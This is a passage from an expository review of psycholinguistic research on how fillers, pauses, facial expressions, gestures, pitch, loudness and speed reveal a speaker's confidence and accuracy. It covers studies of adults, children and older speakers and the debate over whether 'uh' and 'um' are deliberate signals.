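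The group's 2003 conference paper seems to give the opposite result. Its table lists an average of 6.50 out of 7 for answers with a filler and 5.79 for answers without one, although according to the text each feature went with a lower rating. The headings "present" and "absent" are almost certainly swapped. Krahmer and Swerts (2004), in *Signaling and detecting uncertainty in audiovisual speech by children and adults*, give 0.83 with a filler and 0.93 without, which are 5.79 and 6.50 divided by seven. The 2003 table for non-answers, where fillers and delays go with a stronger feeling of knowing, has the same problem.

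Krahmer and Swerts also counted how many of the six features each answer contained. The count correlated with the speaker's feeling of knowing at −.41, so speakers who felt less sure tended to show more of these features, though there were many exceptions.

### Sound, picture or both

Swerts and colleagues then played 60 of the clips to 120 students who had not been speakers. Half of the clips were answers and half were non-answers, and in each half the speaker's feeling of knowing was strong in 15 clips and weak in 15. A third of the students watched the clips with sound, a third watched them in silence, and a third heard only the sound. None of them heard the questions. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how certain the speaker appeared in each answer, and how likely the speaker was to recognise the right answer after each non-answer.

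| | Strong feeling of knowing | Weak feeling of knowing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 4.43 | 2.90 | 1.53 |
| Sound only | 4.89 | 2.67 | 2.22 |
| Sound and picture | 5.05 | 2.37 | 2.69 |

Students could distinguish the two kinds of clip in all three conditions, and did best with both sound and picture. But adding the picture to the sound widened the gap by only about 0.46, less than a third of the gap with the picture alone. Much of what the face shows therefore seems to be audible too, as we would expect if the same difficult search both delays the answer and moves the eyebrows.

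Even in the silent clips, viewers could use a long delay as well as facial expression, because they could see that the speaker's mouth wasn't moving. Swerts and colleagues recognised this problem and planned to repeat the test with the pauses cut from the start of the clips. Until someone separates the two cues, the gap of 1.53 measures the combined effect of expression and visible delay.

The gap was 2.62 for answers and 1.68 for non-answers, so viewers were less accurate about non-answers. They still judged non-answers in the right direction, even though a delay before a non-answer means the opposite of a delay before an answer.

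### Clips from the ends of the scale

The researchers took the clips from each speaker's two highest and two lowest ratings. This is a sensible way to test whether delivery conveys anything about the feeling of knowing, especially as people use rating scales differently, but it makes the viewers' task much easier than judging ordinary replies. The speakers gave the top rating of 7 to 61 per cent of the questions, so two of the 800 replies picked at random would both have a rating of 7 about 37 per cent of the time, and viewers would have no difference in rating to detect.

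An invented example shows how much the choice of clips can affect a viewer's accuracy, even when the viewer's perceptiveness stays the same. Suppose a viewer's rating rises by half a point for every point of the speaker's rating, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. This viewer would correctly order a reply the speaker rated 7 and one the speaker rated 2 about 88 times in 100. If the speaker's ratings were 7 and 6, the viewer would order the replies correctly about 59 times in 100.

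It is also harder for viewers to judge whether the answer is right. On the 0-to-1 scale, the speakers' feeling of knowing averaged 0.94 for correct answers and 0.70 for wrong ones, so even a viewer who read it perfectly would find many wrong answers convincing. The 0.70 figure may be slightly too low. Dividing the 2003 averages by seven reproduces the other figures, but the average for wrong answers, 5.29 out of 7, comes to 0.76.

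Speakers must have rated at least 56 of their 129 wrong answers above 4, the midpoint of the scale, for the average to reach 5.29. Swerts and colleagues compared the viewers' ratings with how the speakers felt, but did not report whether viewers rated wrong answers lower than right ones.

### Seven- and eight-year-olds

Krahmer and Swerts ran the same procedure with 21 children aged seven or eight from a school near Tilburg. The children answered thirty easier questions and gave their ratings on a row of five faces, from sad to smiling. When asked who discovered America, one child said Columbus, another Saddam Hussein and a third pirates.

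The children had a good sense of what they knew. Their average feeling of knowing was 0.96 for right answers, 0.54 for wrong ones and 0.36 for non-answers. The drop from right to wrong answers was larger than the adults', but the two groups answered different questions, so the children weren't necessarily better judges of their own memory.

The children's feeling of knowing averaged 0.74 for answers they gave after a delay and 0.94 for the rest, a slightly larger difference than the adults showed. Their ratings were also lower for answers accompanied by eyebrow movements or odd expressions. The difference was smaller for fillers, with averages of 0.85 for answers that contained one and 0.91 for those that didn't. For non-answers, no feature was reliably related to the children's feeling of knowing.

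Krahmer and Swerts go too far in concluding that fillers appear to have no relation to uncertainty in children. They found a difference of 0.06, but with only fifteen children they could easily have missed a modest relation. The children's difference for high intonation was also 0.06, and it was statistically significant.

Krahmer and Swerts conjecture that the difference arises because children of this age care less than adults about saving face. Some of the children searched their memory for more than thirty seconds without giving any sign of it. The adults hardly ever took more than ten seconds, and when they did take a long time, they nearly always showed that they were still searching. As anecdotal evidence, Krahmer and Swerts mention that one child repeatedly picked her nose during the experiment. They consider this explanation more likely than distraction because distracted children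 would have forgotten the questions, which hardly ever happened.

This would explain why delay was as good a sign of whether a speaker knew the answer in children as in adults, while fillers were not. Searching memory takes time whether or not the speaker cares about the listener, but a child may have to learn to fill the silence. Once learned, the habit is hard to suppress. On a Dutch radio quiz, contestants had to answer questions about their own lives without saying "uh" or "uhm", and most of them said one without noticing.

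Children also acted as judges. Forty students and forty children watched clips of answers, half of each group seeing adult speakers and the other half seeing children. Their average ratings of how certain the speaker was, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| | Speaker's feeling of knowing strong | Speaker's feeling of knowing weak | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults judging adults | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
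| Adults judging children | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Children judging adults | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Children judging children | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

The paper's separate table of gaps swaps 0.26 and 0.19, but its statistical tests fit the averages here, because they show a larger effect of the judge's age than of the speaker's. The slip affects Krahmer and Swerts's conclusion that both children and adults were more accurate about adult speakers. The adults did find children harder to read, but the children did almost equally poorly with both, with gaps that differ by only 0.02.

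Krahmer and Swerts explain adults' trouble judging whether children know an answer by saying that "what is not signaled cannot be detected". Their data only partly support this, because the number of features in an answer correlated with the speaker's feeling of knowing almost as strongly for children (−.39) as for adults (−.41). Perhaps the children's expressions were fainter, or perhaps adults mistook a child's long, blank silence for inattention.

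The reason the children were poor judges is less clear. In 2004 Krahmer and Swerts suggested that people find it hard to interpret behaviour they don't use themselves. A year later they suggested that the children might not yet fully understand other people's uncertainty or how people show it. Research on younger children suggests that at least some of this understanding develops early. In one experiment in *What's New to You?*, four-year-olds saw pictures of two objects they knew, one of which was new to the speaker. When the speaker hesitated, the children tended to look towards the one that was new to the speaker, so they seem to have linked the hesitation to what that particular person knew. The older Dutch children may have found it harder to watch strangers on a screen and turn an impression into a rating than to notice the hesitation.

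### Speakers over seventy

Older people might be harder to read because they tend to show negative emotions less strongly than young adults and more often fail to find a word they know. If someone often has to search for familiar words, a pause is weaker evidence that they don't know the answer.

Visser, Postma-Nilsenova and colleagues (2014), in *Nonverbal Cues of Meta-Memory Awareness in Older Adults*, tested this with 23 people aged 70 to 95, most of them from a nursing home. Each answered twenty questions. On the seven-point scale, the speakers' feeling of knowing averaged 5.37 for answers after a pause of more than a second and 6.45 for quicker ones. It averaged 6.04 for answers with a filler and 6.54 for those without, though the researchers also counted phrases such as "I'm not sure, but I think" as fillers. High intonation and a puzzled face went with lower ratings too. Smiles and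 eyebrow movements were not reliably linked to the ratings.

Visser and colleagues also used software to measure speakers' facial movements and found that puckered lips were linked to a weaker feeling of knowing. This finding needs more caution than the others because the analysis pooled replies from different speakers, so a few people who often puckered their lips and also tended to give low ratings could have produced the link. The analyses of pauses and fillers avoid this problem by comparing answers from the same speaker.

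Forty-two students then watched some of the clips, again without the questions. On average, they rated answers 5.39 when the speaker's feeling of knowing was strong and 2.83 when it was weak, and non-answers 4.33 and 2.40. The gaps of 2.56 and 1.93 are similar to those in the earlier Tilburg experiment, although that experiment included viewers who had only the sound or only the picture. These clips also came from the ends of each speaker's scale. The results don't suggest that older people are harder to read, but a firm comparison would need the same viewers to judge old and young speakers answering the same questions.

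The older speakers' feeling of knowing was about as imperfect a sign of whether they were right as the younger adults' was. It averaged 6.79 for right answers and 5.23 for wrong ones, compared with 6.55 and 5.29 for the younger adults.

### Hands

Avcı, Eskenazi and Göksun (2024), researchers at Koç University in Istanbul, studied whether hand gestures can make up for halting speech. In *Investigating the Influence of Disfluencies and Gestures in Assessing Others' Knowledge*, they showed 42 people short videos of speakers giving directions. Some speakers were fluent and others disfluent, and some in each group gestured. Viewers rated fluent speakers as more knowledgeable, and gestures made no detectable difference.

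The speakers in these videos also differed in their faces, clothes and choice of words, any of which might have affected the ratings. Avcı, Ozer and colleagues (2025) therefore added an experiment with a single actress, described in *Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures*. According to *Confident gestures fail to mask the uncertainty signaled by speech disfluencies* (Dolan, 2025), a news report on the research, 43 new participants watched her give scripted directions either fluently or with planned errors and pauses. She either kept her hands still, made iconic gestures, which depict what the speaker is talking about, or made beat gestures, which follow the rhythm of speech without a specific meaning. Participants again rated the speaker as less knowledgeable when she was disfluent, whatever she did with her hands. Even participants who said they paid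 attention to gestures in daily life did so.

Together, the two experiments are good evidence that disfluency lowers viewers' opinion of what a speaker knows, but weaker evidence that gestures have no effect. Each experiment had only about forty participants, so it could have missed a small effect. The clips were two or three sentences long, and the spoken directions were clear without gestures.

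In the second experiment, the actress's gestures often coincided with her disfluencies, which may also have looked odd. *When Speech Stops, Gesture Stops*, a study of Dutch and Italian speakers, found that people gesture overwhelmingly during fluent speech and tend to hold their hands in place when their speech breaks down. Viewers who rarely see someone gesture while stumbling over words have had little chance to learn what it means. However, Ferrari and Hagoort (2025), cited in *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues* (Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues, 2025), found that people do use beat gestures to judge how confident a speaker is.

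Yılmaz and colleagues studied what gestures and disfluencies reveal about the speaker. They asked 50 students forty questions, such as how many eyes a bee has. The students rated their feeling of knowing as soon as they saw each question. They then saw four possible answers, thought aloud, chose one and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 4. The experimenter sat facing half of the students and behind a curtain for the other half.

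Disfluencies were not related to the first rating, but students who were more disfluent on a question were less confident afterwards. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Tilburg results, because the Tilburg speakers gave their ratings after trying to answer and could take the struggle into account, whereas these students gave their first rating before they tried. Gestures went with higher confidence. Both relations were small. Confidence was about 0.08 points lower for each standard deviation increase in the rate of disfluencies, and 0.07 points higher for the same increase in gestures. The experiment can't show whether gesturing makes people feel surer or feeling sure makes them gesture.

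Neither disfluencies nor gestures predicted whether the chosen answer was right. The students got 42 per cent of the questions right. A modest relation is still possible within the margin of error, with one standard deviation more disfluency lowering that figure to about 38 per cent, but a large one is unlikely, at least for people thinking aloud. The result may not apply to one-word answers like those in the Tilburg experiment. These students spoke about 37 words per question, and about four in five of their disfluencies were silent pauses, which the researchers counted if they lasted longer than a fifth of a second.

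Seeing the listener made no detectable difference either. Students averaged 17.1 disfluencies per 100 words when they could see the experimenter and 17.9 when they couldn't, and they gestured slightly less with the experimenter in view. But the experimenter stayed silent and gave no feedback in either condition, so even students who could see the experimenter may have felt they were talking to themselves. An experimenter who nodded, frowned or asked what they meant might have changed how they spoke.

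## "Uh" and "um": deliberate signals or by-products of difficulty

The students in Istanbul who thought aloud behind a curtain were about as disfluent as those who could see the experimenter. That comparison can't settle whether speakers mean "uh" and "um" as messages to a listener, because the experimenter could hear both groups.

Clark and Fox Tree argue that "uh" and "um" are English words that speakers use as deliberate signals. In their view, speakers say "uh" to announce that they are starting what they expect to be a minor delay, and "um" to announce a major one. Clark and Fox Tree class both words as interjections, like "oh" and "ah", which have conventional forms but don't join with other words into phrases.

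On this account, a listener infers uncertainty by asking why the speaker is delaying, because neither "uh" nor "um" itself means "I'm not sure". When a student says "um" before "hockey", the most likely reason is trouble finding the answer. In other settings, a listener may infer something else. In one of the British conversations, Helen had just finished an interview and said "now I have to see the uh", and the interviewer told her who. Her filler invited him to speak, although an older theory holds that people use fillers to stop others from interrupting. Clark and Fox Tree think one word is unlikely to mean both "let me go on" and "you go on", so they take the announcement of a delay as the basic meaning and the rest as inference.

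### Does "um" predict a longer wait?

Their main evidence comes from 50 face-to-face conversations, about 170,000 words, recorded in Britain between 1961 and 1976. Most of the speakers were academics, and most didn't know they were being recorded. Those who didn't know produced 3,904 fillers. A further delay followed "um" 61 per cent of the time and "uh" 29 per cent of the time. The average pause was 0.68 units after "um" and 0.25 after "uh", where a unit is one beat of the speaker's own rhythm, as judged by the transcribers.

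The averages make the difference in pause length look larger than it is. The shortest pause in the transcripts counts as half a unit, so the average of 0.25 for "uh" must include many cases with no pause at all. Dividing each average by the share of fillers followed by a delay gives about 1.1 units for "um" and 0.9 for "uh". The correction is rough because some of the delays consisted of another filler, but it suggests that "um" and "uh" differ mainly in how often a pause follows and only a little in how long it lasts.

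Language Log's 2014 blog post *Um, there's timing information in Switchboard?* reports similar evidence from a much larger collection of American telephone calls with computer-aligned timings. A silent pause followed 74 per cent of some 21,000 "um"s and about half of some 69,000 "uh"s. But the pauses had almost exactly the same range of lengths after both.

The post also quotes O'Connell and Kowal (2005), who measured the fillers in six media interviews with Hillary Clinton. Most of the "uh"s and "um"s had no silent pause after them, and the lengths of the pauses that did follow "uh" and "um" overlapped almost entirely. O'Connell and Kowal concluded that fillers can't signal a coming delay. But Clinton produced about 90 per cent of those fillers, and one practised interviewee is a poor guide to other speakers. In the telephone calls, a pause was more likely after an "um".

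Clark and Fox Tree partly answer this objection by saying that "minor" and "major" describe how disruptive a delay is, not how long it lasts. A one-second silence that is awkward in the middle of a phrase may pass unnoticed between phrases. That would explain why the measured delays differ so little, but it also makes the proposal harder to test.

The original claim about length may be right for answers to factual questions. In Smith and Clark's quiz, the pause averaged 4.12 seconds after "um" and 1.00 after "uh". Someone searching for a half-forgotten name can be stuck for a long time, which seldom happens in a telephone chat. Yet Brennan and Williams's listeners judged speakers equally unsure after either filler when the delays were equally long.

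### Control without a message

The psycholinguist Willem Levelt took the opposite view, that "uh" is a symptom of trouble in speaking and otherwise doesn't seem to mean anything. Clark and Fox Tree object that speakers have too much control over their fillers for that. Lecturers at Columbia University said 3.23 fillers a minute when lecturing and 5.18 in interviews, even though they paused more when lecturing. In an experiment, people said 8.98 fillers a minute when speaking freely but only 2.06 when speaking in time to a metronome, though their overall speaking rate was the same. People also said "uh" and "um" less as they got drunker, although alcohol presumably doesn't make it easier to plan a sentence.

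These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that "um" is a reflex that occurs whenever speech stalls, but they don't show that it is a message. An "um" could be a by-product of difficulty even if speakers can suppress it, just as a cough is a symptom of a cold even if a person can hold it back for a while.

The way fillers attach to other words also suggests planning. Speakers often run a filler into the word before it, so that "but uh" comes out as "bu-tuh". Clark and Fox Tree never heard anyone run a filler into the word after it, which makes sense if the speaker has planned "but" and "uh" together and doesn't yet have the next word. Fillers also differ between languages, so people must learn them. Spanish speakers use "este" and Japanese speakers "ano", both of which come from words for pointing things out. But people can use a learned word without meaning it as a signal. An English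 speaker who hits a thumb says "ow" and a French speaker says "aïe", usually without having decided to tell anyone about it.

Some "um"s are certainly deliberate. A commenter on the Language Log post typed that driver's ed in China might be "more, um, intensive" than in America. He had time to find the word and was pretending to search for a tactful one. The joke works because readers know what a real search sounds like. But it doesn't show whether a student who says "um" before "hockey" intends it as a signal.

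### Three tests of a designed signal

Finlayson (2014), in *Testing the roles of disfluency and rate of speech*, applies three criteria proposed by Kraljic and Brennan. To count as designed, a feature of speech must occur regularly in particular circumstances, listeners must be able to interpret it, and speakers must vary it according to what they want to communicate. Fillers meet the first two criteria, but so does coughing, since people with colds cough regularly and others can tell that they are ill, so only the third criterion distinguishes a deliberate signal from a symptom.

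Finlayson and Corley (2012), in *Disfluency in dialogue*, tested whether "uh" and "um" are deliberate signals by comparing speech with and without a partner. Twenty students in Edinburgh named pictures in two settings. In one, they spoke alone, having been told that a researcher needed recordings of speech sounds. In the other, they described the pictures to a partner behind a partition, who had to lay out matching cards. Some pictures were easy to name, such as a car, and others were hard, such as a llama. A second experiment, with 24 students, used blurred versions to make naming harder still.

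The partner was secretly working for the experimenters and used an unusual name for some pictures. Students picked these names up. In the first experiment they used the unusual name 47 per cent of the time after hearing it from the partner, compared with 11 per cent when speaking alone. The partner therefore clearly affected which words they chose. The share of pictures that they named disfluently hardly changed:

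| | Alone | With a partner |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pictures | 9% | 9% |
| Hard pictures | 18% | 23% |
| Easy pictures, blurred | 10% | 11% |
| Hard pictures, blurred | 31% | 35% |

Difficulty made students much more disfluent, but having company made no detectable difference. Company also did not change the mix of pauses, repetitions, drawn-out words and fillers.

The result is weaker for "uh" and "um" than for all disfluencies together. Across both experiments, students used only 39 fillers when alone and 43 with a partner, far too few to rule out a moderate difference. The estimate for all disfluencies is also imprecise. The odds of a disfluent description were about 1.18 times as high with a partner, but the 95 per cent interval implied by the published figures runs from about 0.84 to 1.65.

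Perhaps people used to conversation keep signalling out of habit when nobody is there. Finlayson and Corley concede that this would make the signal theory very hard to test, but they also cite an experiment in which people gestured more in conversation, even on the telephone, than when speaking alone. Habit didn't keep those speakers gesturing at the same rate without a partner, so it isn't obvious why it should keep people using fillers at the same rate.

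Other evidence on the third criterion is mixed. Finlayson also analysed recorded dialogues in which one person guides another along a route on a map, and found no sign that speakers adapted their hesitations to the situation, as they would if hesitations were designed signals. Nicholson, Bard and colleagues (2005) had used a version of the same task with 36 speakers and linked certain types of disfluency to particular goals in the dialogue, depending on whether the speaker had attended to the listener's feedback. That link could reflect intention, but some goals may also take more planning. In a study that Finlayson and Corley cite, autistic adults said fewer fillers than a comparison group but repeated themselves and paused silently more often. If autistic speakers adapt less to their listeners, this fits the idea that fillers serve the listener, but people can also differ in how they hesitate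 without choosing to.

For now, the simplest explanation is that most fillers are by-products of difficulty, though speakers learn their form as part of their language. The evidence doesn't rule out that people sometimes use them as deliberate signals.

### New shapes and old ones

Whatever speakers intend, a filler is useful to listeners if it occurs more often in some circumstances than in others. Barr tested this with abstract shapes, which have no ready-made names. Eighteen people described them to a research assistant, who had to pick out the right one from a pair. Some shapes were new, and others the speaker had described before. Speakers began with a filler in 55 per cent of the descriptions of new shapes and 39 per cent of those of old ones. Separating "uh" from "um" shows a much sharper contrast:

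| How the description began | New shape | Old shape | Share new |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filler | 45 | 63 | 42% |
| "Uh" | 11 | 23 | 32% |
| "Um" | 44 | 18 | 71% |
| All descriptions | 100 | 104 | 49% |

Of the descriptions that began with "um", 71 per cent were of new shapes, compared with 32 per cent of those that began with "uh" and 49 per cent of all descriptions. A listener who treated the two fillers alike would learn little, because 57 per cent of the descriptions that began with either one were of new shapes. The fillers may differ because speakers need only a moment to retrieve a description they have used before, but longer to invent one.

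Barr then asked whether listeners use this difference. Listeners heard recorded descriptions and clicked on the shape described. Some descriptions of new shapes began with "um" and a pause of 1.8 seconds, and some descriptions of old shapes with "uh" and a pause of 0.6 seconds. Others began with a cough, a sniffle or a cleared throat instead. Listeners identified new shapes 308 milliseconds faster after "um" than after one of these noises, and were more likely to start moving the mouse towards the new shape before the description began. "Uh" did not help listeners with old shapes in these ways.

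The 308-millisecond difference calls for caution, because Barr also tracked listeners' eyes and found no matching advantage. And the cough may have slowed listeners down, so the difference doesn't prove that the "um" sped them up.

Barr's small experiment with made-up colour names, described earlier, suggests that listeners may also take a hesitation as a sign that something is a poor example of its category. Barr thinks speakers probably don't intend that message, and compares fillers to hand gestures that partly reveal what the speaker is thinking.

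### Listeners consider the cause

Listeners could get this benefit simply by learning that new things tend to follow "um", or by considering what the speaker would find difficult.

*The role of fillers in listener attributions for speaker disfluency* (Barr and Seyfeddinipur, 2009) reports an experiment designed to separate these possibilities. Ninety-two students listened to recorded descriptions of abstract images and clicked on the matching image in each pair. After four descriptions, they saw a pair in which only one image had already been described to them. They then heard either an "um" or a noise such as a cough, followed by a description of the new image. The speaker was either the one they had been hearing or a second one, who hadn't described either image, so both were new to her.

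If listeners merely associated "um" with things that were new to themselves, the change of speaker should have made no difference. It did. The mouse pointer started midway between the images, and before the description began it had moved the following average share of the distance towards the new one:

| | After "um" | After a noise |
|---|---|---|
| Same speaker as before | 11% | 1% |
| Different speaker | 1% | 4% |

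This also answers the worry that the coughs distracted listeners, because they should have done so equally whoever was speaking. But the effect was small and appeared only during the wait before the description. Once the description began, listeners moved towards the right image no faster after an "um" than after a cough.

Barr and Seyfeddinipur conclude that listeners take the speaker's perspective. Listeners must at least keep track of what each speaker has already described. But they could do that and still rely on a learned rule, such as "people say 'um' before things they haven't mentioned yet", without considering why speakers do this.

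Better evidence of reasoning about causes comes from Arnold, Hudson Kam and Tanenhaus (2007). They built on *The Old and Thee, uh, New*, a 2004 eye-tracking experiment by Arnold, Tanenhaus and colleagues, in which hearing "thee, uh, candle" biased listeners towards an object that nobody had mentioned yet. In the 2007 experiments, as Barr and Seyfeddinipur describe them, people who heard "click on thee uh" expected the speaker to name an unusual shape rather than an everyday object such as an apple. Some listeners were told that the speaker had object agnosia, a condition that makes it hard to recognise everyday objects, and they no longer expected the unusual shape. An apple would be difficult for such a speaker too, so the hesitation didn't favour either object.

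A rule learned from ordinary speakers can't easily explain this, because few of the listeners can have had much practice listening to people with agnosia. They seem to have worked out how the condition would affect someone's speech.

Listeners didn't make such allowances when a loud noise or a beep could have distracted the speaker. They went on expecting the unusual shape, even though they said afterwards that the noise had been distracting. The noise came within a second of the hesitation, so they may not have had time to take it into account. Barr and Seyfeddinipur suggest another reason. A speaker who stops for a passing plane doesn't need to explain the delay, so an "uh" may still sound like a sign of some other trouble.

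Listeners can also learn when a particular speaker tends to say "uh". In an eye-tracking study described by the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics (2019), one group of Dutch listeners heard a speaker say "uh" before uncommon words such as "igloo", and they looked at the igloo before they heard its name. Another group heard a speaker say "uh" before common words such as "hand", and they learned to adjust their predictions. People have little obvious reason to struggle to name a hand, so these listeners probably learned the speaker's habit without inferring a reason for it.

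In the invented quiz from the start, fillers occurred in 15 per cent of right answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and an "um" lowered the chance of a right answer from 80 per cent to 60. Suppose the speaker also has another reason to hesitate, such as using a foreign language, and that this alone would put a filler into half of all answers, right or wrong. Fillers would then occur in 57.5 per cent of right answers and 70 per cent of wrong ones. An answer with a filler would have about a 77 per cent chance of being right, so the filler would be almost no warning of a wrong answer. An answer without one would still be right 85 per cent of the time. A listener who knows about the language problem should therefore largely ignore fillers but can still take some reassurance from a fluent answer.

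### What a speaker can hide

Finlayson and Corley compare disfluency to smoke, which accompanies fire without anyone choosing it. People can infer a fire from smoke, and a listener can likewise infer from an "um" that the speaker is having difficulty, whether or not the speaker meant to admit it.

Whether fillers are deliberate matters more when the speaker wants to seem surer than they are. A bluffer could leave out "um" as easily as "I think" if it were purely a chosen word, but leaving it out takes effort if it is a by-product. Contestants on the Dutch radio quiz who had to avoid "uh" mostly failed. Fillers are therefore harder to suppress than hedges, though it can be done. The Columbia lecturers had learned to remove the sound but not the delay, since they used fewer fillers in their lectures while pausing more.

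A long silence may therefore be better evidence of difficulty than an "um" when the speaker is practised, but listeners seem to treat the "um" as the stronger sign. Listeners in Brennan and Williams's study thought speakers were surer of their answers after a silent pause than after a filled one of the same length. So someone who learns to pause silently instead of saying "um" could seem more credible without knowing any more.

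Even people with nothing to hide differ widely in how often they say "uh" and "um". Among 65 of the speakers in the British conversations, the rate ranged from 1.2 to 88.5 fillers per thousand words. An "um" probably has a particular cause when it comes from someone who rarely says it, but it is unremarkable from someone who says it often. A listener who has just met a speaker has no way of knowing which kind they are.

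## Pitch, loudness and speed: separating confidence from accuracy

Even a one-word answer with no "um", hedge or long pause can sound unsure because of its pitch, loudness or speed. *From Delays to Densities* (2024), a paper on conveying uncertain data in speech, text and charts, summarises earlier research showing that confident people tend to talk faster and louder, and to let their pitch fall at the end. Most of this research compared delivery with how sure the speakers felt, or how sure an experimenter had asked them to sound. People who feel sure also tend to be right more often, so a loud voice could be linked to feeling sure, to being right, or to both.

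Goupil and Aucouturier (2021), in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, separated confidence from accuracy by controlling how much speakers could see. Forty French speakers each sat alone at a computer, which flashed an invented word such as "bazin" for 16 milliseconds. A masking pattern appeared 16 to 116 milliseconds after the word did and limited the time they had to take it in. They then saw two words, such as "bazin" and "bizan", and said aloud the one they thought had appeared. Finally, they rated how clearly they had seen it and, from 1 to 4, how sure they were of their answer. Each person did this 256 times, which gave 9,033 usable recordings.

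People who saw nothing could still pick the right word half the time, so some right answers came with low confidence. Someone who misread "bizan" as "bazin" could be sure and wrong. With enough answers of both kinds, Goupil and Aucouturier could estimate how right answers differed from wrong ones at the same confidence rating and delay before the mask, and how sure answers differed from unsure ones when both were right or both were wrong.

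### What went with confidence and what went with accuracy

Speakers' pitch rose and then fell during the word when they were sure, but fell and then rose when they were unsure, much like the rising tone of doubtful quiz answers. Pitch was related to both confidence and accuracy in the first half of the word, but only to confidence in the last quarter. The average pitch across the word was about the same whether speakers were sure or not.

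Sure answers were louder than unsure ones, but loudness was related to accuracy, and confidence had no detectable relation to it once the analysis took accuracy into account. Confidence was related to duration. Unexpectedly, speakers said a word more slowly when they were sure of it.

The evidence for the split is weaker for loudness than for pitch. Right answers were 0.07 standard deviations louder than wrong ones when confidence was held constant. Each step up the confidence scale added 0.013 when accuracy was held constant, or about 0.04 from the lowest rating to the highest. The margin of error around that 0.04 includes both zero and 0.07, so loudness may also increase with confidence, but too weakly for this experiment to detect.

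The speakers had no audience, so a rising tone isn't only a way of asking a listener for confirmation. Goupil and Aucouturier conclude that these features are natural signs of confidence, which appear whether or not the speaker means to communicate. But the speakers knew the computer was recording them, and they may have kept up habits from conversation, as people may also do when they say "um" alone.

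### A score of 60 per cent

Goupil and Aucouturier then tested whether a computer program could distinguish right answers from wrong ones by pitch, loudness and duration alone. The program compared each new answer with answers already labelled right or wrong. For each feature, it found the five most similar labelled answers, then classified the new answer by a majority vote of the fifteen. Half of the test answers were right, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

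| Speaker's confidence | Program's score |
|---|---|
| 4 (fully confident) | 60.2% |
| 3 | 54.6% |
| 2 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 53.2% |
| All levels | 54.5% |

When the researchers shuffled the labels "right" and "wrong" at random, the program scored 50.2 per cent, so its overall gain over chance was about four points. The often-quoted 60 per cent is the best of four results. The score is an F-value, which combines two kinds of error and equals the percentage of correct classifications if the program does equally well on right and wrong answers. The program did about as well at telling sure answers from unsure ones, with a score of 56.3 per cent.

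The 60 per cent result is still surprising, because these speakers had given the top confidence rating to both their right and wrong answers. Goupil and Aucouturier take this to mean that a voice can carry information about accuracy that the speaker is unaware of. Another possibility is that the rating scale was too coarse. Someone who feels 99 per cent sure of one answer and 90 per cent sure of another may give both a 4, and their voice may reflect that difference in confidence.

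Such a program would be a poor way to catch confident mistakes. Suppose 90 out of 100 fully confident answers are right, and the program classifies 60 per cent of each kind correctly. It would flag 6 of the 10 wrong answers, but also 36 of the 90 right ones. Only 6 of the 42 flagged answers, or 14 per cent, would be wrong, compared with 10 per cent of all answers.

Unlike a stranger, the program had also learned from the same forty speakers it was tested on, and the researchers had adjusted each recording for how that person usually said that word. Without such a baseline, loudness is hard to interpret. In *Can we hear physical and social space together through prosody?* (2023), one speaker followed instructions to sound doubtful or confident, either quietly or loudly. Her loud confident words were only 2.3 decibels louder than her loud doubtful ones, but almost 9 decibels louder than her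 quiet confident ones. So a doubtful person calling across a room will usually be louder than a confident person talking softly.

### The same split in remembered words

Reading a flashed word tests eyesight more than memory. Wilschut, Sense and van Rijn (2026), in *Cognitive and metacognitive markers of memory retrieval performance in speech prosody*, looked for the same split between confidence and accuracy in a memory task. Forty students in Groningen learned the English translations of 35 Lithuanian words. They saw each Lithuanian word, said the translation aloud and marked their confidence on a slider. The experiment produced 5,186 usable answers. As in the earlier experiment, the students were alone with a computer.

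Before collecting the data, the researchers specified three statistical models. In the first, loudness reflects the strength of the memory, while final pitch and speed reflect confidence. In the second, all three features reflect memory strength, and in the third, all three reflect confidence. The first model fitted best.

Loudness correlated with accuracy at .12, and accuracy with confidence at .39. If loudness were related to confidence only through accuracy, and the relations were linear, its correlation with confidence would be the product of the two, about .05. It was .06. A rise in pitch at the end correlated with confidence at −.12. If it were related to accuracy only through confidence, its correlation with accuracy would be about −.05, and it was −.04. Speed correlated with confidence at −.18, so by the same calculation its correlation with accuracy would be about −.07. It was −.11,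 which means that slow answers were right more often than the speakers' confidence would explain.

All of these correlations are small. Loudness accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in accuracy, and Wilschut and colleagues say that such cues are unlikely to be noticeable in a single answer. Differences between the words themselves may also affect the results, because a student who mistranslates a Lithuanian word usually says a different English word from one who gets it right, and some words are naturally louder than others. The earlier experiment with flashed words avoided this problem by using the same invented word as the right answer on some trials and the wrong one on others.

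The split is less clear in longer speech. In *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners*, Gustafsson, Laukka and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,344 statements by people in Sweden who had watched a film of a staged crime. Correct statements were louder and faster, with shorter pauses, and so were statements the witnesses were completely sure of. This doesn't contradict the split, because the researchers analysed accuracy and confidence separately. If confident statements are usually right, a feature related only to confidence or only to accuracy will seem related to both.

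The witnesses' statements also help to explain the odd result for speed. They were faster when the witnesses were sure, whereas people in both single-word experiments spoke more slowly when sure. Doubt lengthens the pauses in a statement lasting several seconds. A single word has almost no room for pauses, so its duration depends mainly on how the speaker pronounces it.

### Finding out what listeners listen for

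*Listeners’ perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker* (Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues, 2021) used reverse correlation to find out how pitch, loudness and speed each affect listeners. In this method, researchers play people random sounds and work out from their choices what they were listening for.

The researchers recorded a man and a woman saying ten invented words and removed the natural differences in pitch, loudness and length. They then used software to vary all three at random at several points within each word. For example, one version might start quietly and end high, while another started loudly and stayed level. A listener heard two versions of the same word in the same voice and chose the one that sounded more certain. After the listener had made 880 choices, the researchers subtracted the average of the rejected versions from the average of the chosen ones.

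Four invented pairs show how this works. Pitch is in cents, or hundredths of a semitone, and loudness in decibels, both measured from the level of the original recording:

| Pair | Final pitch, chosen | Final pitch, rejected | Loudness in the middle, chosen | Loudness in the middle, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −80 | +60 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | +10 | +90 | −2 | +2 |
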